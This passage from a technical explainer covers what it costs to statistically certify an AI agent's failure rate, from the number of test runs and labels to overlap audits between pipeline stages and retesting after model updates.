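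Recorded run outcomes can't calibrate a gate that asks for help and then continues. If a person corrects step 7, the agent sees different inputs at steps 8 to 20 than it did in the recorded run, so the recorded outcome no longer applies. Lin and colleagues argue that standard abstention methods don't directly extend to agents partly because later states depend on earlier decisions. Setting KnowNo's threshold also requires the model's confidence in the right action at every step, and the outcome of a failed run doesn't reveal what the right action was.

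A successful run reveals the correct action at each step if only one sequence of actions leads to success. Calibrating on successful runs alone then requires no step labels, but those runs come from tasks that are easy for the agent. If the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks without help, a threshold that covers 90% of the successful runs might cover none of the others, which would bring overall coverage down to 54%.

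A better plan is to check the outcome of every run and have people label the correct actions only for the failed runs. With 400 runs of 20 steps and a 10% failure rate, people would check 400 outcomes and label at most 800 steps instead of all 8,000. This again requires a single correct path and an outcome check that catches every failure.

### What failures and narrow margins add

Twenty-nine runs are enough only if none of them fails, and good agents often fail this test. An agent that fails in 5% of runs, half the permitted rate, passes only 23% of the time, and one that fails in 1% of runs passes 75% of the time. To have a 75% chance of passing the separate tests on 23,920 steps, an agent would need an end-to-end error rate of about 0.02%.

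Each failure the owner allows makes the test longer. If the owner allows one failure, certifying a 10% limit at 95% confidence takes 46 runs. Allowing two failures takes 61 runs, five takes 103 and ten takes 167.

The owner has to choose the test in advance. An owner who plans for 29 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 46 gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 10% would then pass 7.2% of the time, more than the permitted 5%. Sequential tests, like those for monitoring a run, let the owner check the results repeatedly, but they usually need somewhat more data than a fixed test of the same strength.

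How long the test must be depends mostly on the margin between the true failure rate and the limit. These are the numbers of runs that give an agent a 95% chance of passing:

| True failure rate | Margin below the 10% limit | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 points | 61 |
| 5% | 5 points | about 300 |
| 8% | 2 points | about 2,200 |
| 9% | 1 point | about 9,300 |

Halving a small margin roughly quadruples the number of runs required, because random variation in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

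The number of labels also depends on the formula, particularly for small error budgets. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to be from its true value. With 5,000 calibration examples, a correction of two percentage points gives about 98% confidence. That correction is tolerable for a run-level limit of 10%. For a step with a 0.5% budget, even a correction of a quarter of a point would require 320,000 examples at the same confidence. Exact binomial limits, which the figures in this section use unless stated otherwise, need far fewer examples because rare errors vary less.

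### KnowNo's labelling bill

Ren and colleagues spent four hours labelling 400 multi-step runs, or 36 seconds per run. For their single-step tasks, labelling 400 examples took one and a half hours, or 13.5 seconds per decision.

With 400 runs, the designers would have had to calibrate the food-sorting robot to a failure rate of about 20% to get the 99% confidence they wanted that it would stay within its 25% limit. The same 400 runs could support a limit as low as 1.1%, but only with the threshold set at the single worst score.

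The food-sorting robot makes three decisions per run, so 36 seconds per run comes to 12 seconds per decision. At that speed, labeling the 580 steps needed to certify the 20-step invoice agent directly would take about two hours, and the 23,920 labels for separate certification would take about 80 hours. Invoices would probably take longer, because KnowNo's scenarios were short descriptions of a few objects, drawn at random from a list of possibilities that the designers had written, so the designers already knew the intended goal. If an accountant needed two minutes per step, the two totals would be 19 hours and almost 800 hours.

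### What it costs to prove that errors overlap

An owner can subtract the overlap between two steps' errors from the union bound only after proving that the overlap exists, and the proof also requires labels.

The audit of Li's two-stage pipeline uses a sample of n freshly labelled cases. The lower confidence limit on the overlap q₁₂ is above zero exactly when the sample contains at least one double miss, a case that both stages miss. This happens with probability 1 − (1−q₁₂)ⁿ, so the audit needs roughly 3/q₁₂ cases for a 95% chance of including a double miss. In the earlier example, where each stage has a 5% miss rate, that is about 1,200 cases if the misses are independent and about 180 if their correlation is 0.298.

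Li also proves that no method can do much better. At 95% confidence, any valid procedure with a 95% chance of proving a positive overlap needs at least about 2.3/q₁₂ cases, because a sample without a double miss looks the same whether double misses are rare or impossible.

A positive overlap still may not bring the certified failure rate below the original target. That depends on the margin γ between the target and the true rate, and the audit size grows with 1/γ². Li's formula for a sufficient audit is

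> n ≥ (√ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β))² / (2γ²),

where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong certificate and β the permitted chance of failing to get one. With both at 5%, this is about 6/γ². At the 10% target, an average of 4.8% of cases in the device-probing task had a miss, which leaves a margin of 5.2 points and calls for about 2,200 cases. The server-attack task averaged 9.8%, with a margin of 0.2 points, and would need about 1.5 million. The formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, so an exact limit would need fewer, but the second figure would remain far out of reach.

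Li ran the audit at two sizes. The direct bound in the table comes from counting the cases in which at least one stage missed. All figures are averages over the 12 combinations of dataset and model:

| | Small audit | Enlarged audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, server attacks | 397 | 3,500 |
| Cases, device probing | 109 | 1,376 |
| Certified overlap | 0.24% | 0.69% |
| Direct bound on runs with a miss | 12.4% | 8.6% |

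The small audit produced a worse limit than the 10% that the union bound guarantees on average without any audit, because its sampling error was so large. For example, the 99% upper limit is 11.6% if 5 of 109 cases have a miss, but about 6.4% if 66 of 1,376 do, which is nearly the same rate. The comparison slightly favors the union bound, because its 10% is an average over calibration draws, while the audit's limit applies to the particular gates in use.

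The enlarged audit brought the direct bound below 10% for all six models on device probing but for only one of six on server attacks, where the other five had bounds as high as 11.9%. Of the 60 individual calibrated versions of the pipeline, 56 had a certified overlap above zero, but only 38 had a direct bound below 10%.

Li also calculated a modular bound, which adds the certified limits for the two stages and subtracts the certified overlap. Even with the enlarged audit, this bound averaged 9.9%, barely below the target. Before the overlap was subtracted, the limits added up to 10.6%, because each includes its own allowance for sampling error. An owner who can see both stages' results on the same cases should therefore count the failed cases directly.

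### Paying again after a change

A new model can often rescore cases that people have already labelled. But KnowNo's model generates the answer options, so replacing it could mean spending another four hours labelling 400 runs.

A certificate for the whole agent covers only the version that the owner tested. Any change that affects which actions the agent takes, including a new threshold, requires new runs. If the steps were certified separately, the owner could recheck only the gate that changed, but in the 20-step example that would take 1,196 labels, about twice the 580 needed to check every step of 29 complete runs. The other steps' certificates may also become invalid, because the new gate can change the inputs to later steps.

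An agent that fails in 5% of runs needs about 300 runs for a good chance of passing each test, so testing monthly updates would take about 3,600 runs a year. Each certificate also has a 5% chance of being wrong. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate at 5% over 12 updates, the owner has to divide that 5% among the 12 certificates, which raises the minimum test from 29 clean runs to 53.

This takes much less work if the owner stores test tasks with their correct results, because a program can then run each new version in a test environment and check the results without a person. The owner can also try ten finished versions on the same stored tasks and pick one that passes, as long as each version has to complete 51 runs without a failure instead of 29. The higher requirement isn't enough if developers look at the failures and repair the agent until it passes. In that case, the repaired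 agent has to be tested on fresh tasks.

Stored tasks also stop being useful when the work changes. Li concludes that moving to another network requires either recalibrating on data from the new environment or using a method that adapts to the change. In the original experiments, calibration used 500 labelled cases for one dataset and 150 for the other, before any audit.
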